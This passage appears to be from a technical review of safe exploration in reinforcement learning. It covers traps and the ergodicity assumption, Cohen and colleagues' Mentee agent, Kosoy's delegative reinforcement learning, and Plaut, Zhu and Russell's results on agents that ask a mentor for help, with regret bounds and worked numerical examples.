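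The theorem appears to be false for distant dangers. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, home gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a 45-step path with no reward leads from home to a cliff. Let an agent explore as BayesExp does, except that it treats the end of the path as a known trap and always turns back before reaching it. Even if the end led to a reward of 1 forever, walking there from home would be worth only about 0.1, so the agent loses nothing by staying at home. Its value gap can be large only on the path, where it spends a vanishing share of its time. The agent is therefore weakly optimal and never falls off the cliff, although it could walk there from home at any time.

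The argument does work if the danger is close enough that a permanent reward of 1 behind it is worth more, at the start of the sequence, than what the agent already earns. In this example, the danger can be up to about 13 steps away. For such dangers the argument also extends to optimality in mean, which Cohen and colleagues do not discuss. Both weak optimality and optimality in mean require the running average of the agent's expected gap to go to zero. If the agent stopped testing with positive probability, this average would not go to zero in the environment with the heaven.

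Cohen and colleagues also state without proof that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if there is a heaven. By contrast, a Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which they call reasonable given their result.

### The dispute over ergodicity

Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming ergodic MDPs, by which Cohen and colleagues mean communicating ones. Solutions often still work when their simplifying assumptions are slightly wrong. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise, for example, often does only a little worse with real noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that relies on it may fail catastrophically in a real environment, even though the assumption rules such failure out of the analysis. They suspect that the assumption has misled researchers about how to design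 safe exploration.

Leike and colleagues call their recoverability assumption unavoidable for a regret bound. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why, using a pair of environments much like heaven and hell. An agent with no other source of information has linear regret in at least one of them.

The two positions are compatible. An agent that learns only from its own actions needs some assumption that excludes fatal mistakes, but needing the assumption for a proof does not make it true of the world. Cohen and colleagues say their result justifies the ergodicity assumption in one sense, since it shows how bleak an agent's prospects are without it. The alternative is to give the agent another source of information, either advance knowledge of which actions are safe or access to someone who has that knowledge.

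### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never chooses exploratory actions itself. It either follows the Bayes-optimal policy for its current beliefs or lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. Let $J_m(h)$ be the information that Mentee expects to gain, about both the environment and the mentor's policy, if the mentor acts for $m$ steps from history $h$. The probability of deferring to the mentor at step $t$ is the sum of the terms

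$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \frac{\eta\, J_m(h_{<t-k})}{m^3(m+1)}\right\}$$

over all lengths $m$ and all $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, leaving out any $k$ larger than the number of past steps. The design resembles Inq, but the information comes from watching the mentor instead of from the most informative policy.

The theorems assume a bounded horizon, a prior with finite entropy, and classes that contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually falls short of the mentor's by at most an arbitrarily small amount. As with Inq, the information to be gained is finite, so Mentee's forecasts of what happens under the mentor's policy and under its own both become accurate. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, these forecasts would show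 it, and Mentee would change its behaviour. Mentee may also surpass the mentor.

However, both values in this comparison start from the history Mentee has reached. If Mentee destroys itself, the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, because Mentee may enter a trap while acting on its own beliefs.

Suppose Mentee faces the earlier machine, which gives a reward of 0.8 per step if its lever is left alone. Mentee considers it 90% likely that pulling the lever raises the reward to 1 instead of destroying the machine, so it values pulling the lever at 0.9. The mentor knows that the lever destroys the machine and never pulls it. Mentee learns to predict this but infers nothing about the lever, because its beliefs about the mentor and about the environment are independent. It pulls the lever the first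 time it acts for itself. The mentor makes exploration safer but is no real substitute for recoverability, since the theorem holds in every environment only because it doesn't count past losses.

The experiment added traps to the kind of 10 × 10 gridworld used to test Inq. A dispenser gave an average reward of 0.75 per step, and a trap gave $-30$ at every step forever. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, and better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor at 6.7% of steps, with a reported uncertainty of 2.5 percentage points.

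Two features of the test favoured Mentee. It was the only learning agent with a mentor who knew where the traps were. Its prior also gave each unknown cell at least a 25% chance of being a trap, so the expected loss was at least 7.5 per step, while the reward from any cell was at most 1. Mentee therefore had good reason to avoid unknown cells until the mentor had walked on them. Its beliefs give it no such reason for caution in the lever example.

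### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy avoids the problem with the lever by letting the agent infer from the advisor's behaviour which actions are safe. Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both an MDP and how the advisor would act in it. The advisor must be "$\varepsilon$-sane" under every hypothesis, which means two things:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
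- In every state, it takes some action that is optimal for all sufficiently far-sighted agents with probability above $\varepsilon$.

This assumption about the advisor replaces recoverability, so the environment may contain traps. In a bandit, no arm is a trap, so even an advisor that acts at random is sane if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor could therefore have large regret.

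The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with an added safety check. The agent takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor and observes what the advisor does. It discards every hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

In the lever example with equal prior weights, the advisor pulls a good lever with probability 0.2 per delegated step and never pulls a deadly one. When the agent draws the good-lever hypothesis, its policy is to pull the lever, but this is unsafe under the deadly-lever hypothesis, so it delegates. If the advisor pulls the lever, the agent learns that it is good. Otherwise, each such step multiplies the odds that the lever is good by 0.8. With $\eta = 0.01$, the agent discards the good-lever hypothesis after 21 such steps and never pulls the lever.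 If the lever is good, the agent makes this mistake with probability $0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$.

Kosoy discounts geometrically and lets $\gamma$ approach 1, so that roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. Regret is measured from the first step, as a difference in discounted value on a scale from 0 to 1, so it includes the loss from every trap the agent enters. It is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegated steps is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ with high probability. If 10,000 times as many steps matter, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. Delegations stay rare because each one is expected to provide a minimum amount of information, and the agent starts with only $\ln N$ units of uncertainty.

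The regret bound also contains a factor of about $N^{3/2}$. For ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a cost parameter of 10 for non-fatal errors, the bound limits regret only when the effective horizon is at least about 300 million steps, even if the unspecified constant is 1. The designer must set $\eta$ and the interval length for a particular $\gamma$. The analysis covers only finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions.

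### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so it cannot ask its mentor about every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore assumes "local generalisation", which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one state, it is almost as safe in similar states. States are points in an $n$-dimensional space, and copying the mentor's action from a state at distance $x$ raises the risk of catastrophe by at most $Lx$, where $L$ is a constant.

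Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor at a vanishing share of steps, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent infer it in another. With $L = 1$, 10,000 sections and a million steps, an agent that has asked in only 1,000 sections makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent has only about a 0.001% chance of surviving.

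The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the Littlestone dimension or, if the states are not too concentrated, by the less demanding VC dimension. Under these conditions, their algorithm's total additional risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. They left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions.

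Plaut and colleagues answered this question in 2025. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby state. If it has not, it asks the mentor. An agent whose mentor never pulls the lever will never pull it either, because it asks whenever it predicts that the mentor would.

Local generalisation now concerns transition probabilities: the mentor's action from a state at distance $x$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $Lx$. For an $n$-dimensional state space, regret and the expected number of questions are both of order

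$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Regret compares the agent with the mentor when both start in the same state and then go their own ways. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$.

The proof bounds the agent's total deviation from the mentor's transition probabilities over a run of $T$ steps. If this total is $x$, the agent's distribution over states differs from the mentor's by at most $x$ at every step, which adds at most about $Tx$ to regret. The total must therefore go to zero, not just the average per step. For $n = 1$ and 100 million steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions without asking the mentor. Each deviates by at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 0.01.

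This result assumes a mentor and local generalisation instead of recoverability. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent never uses rewards, so it can't discover that another policy would be better than the mentor's. The dimension of the state space, $n$, is a more serious limit. For $n = 1$, the formula allows the agent to ask questions at about 1% of 100 million steps, but for $n = 10$ it allows them at about 43%. The agent must also measure distances between states exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something that does not yet exist.
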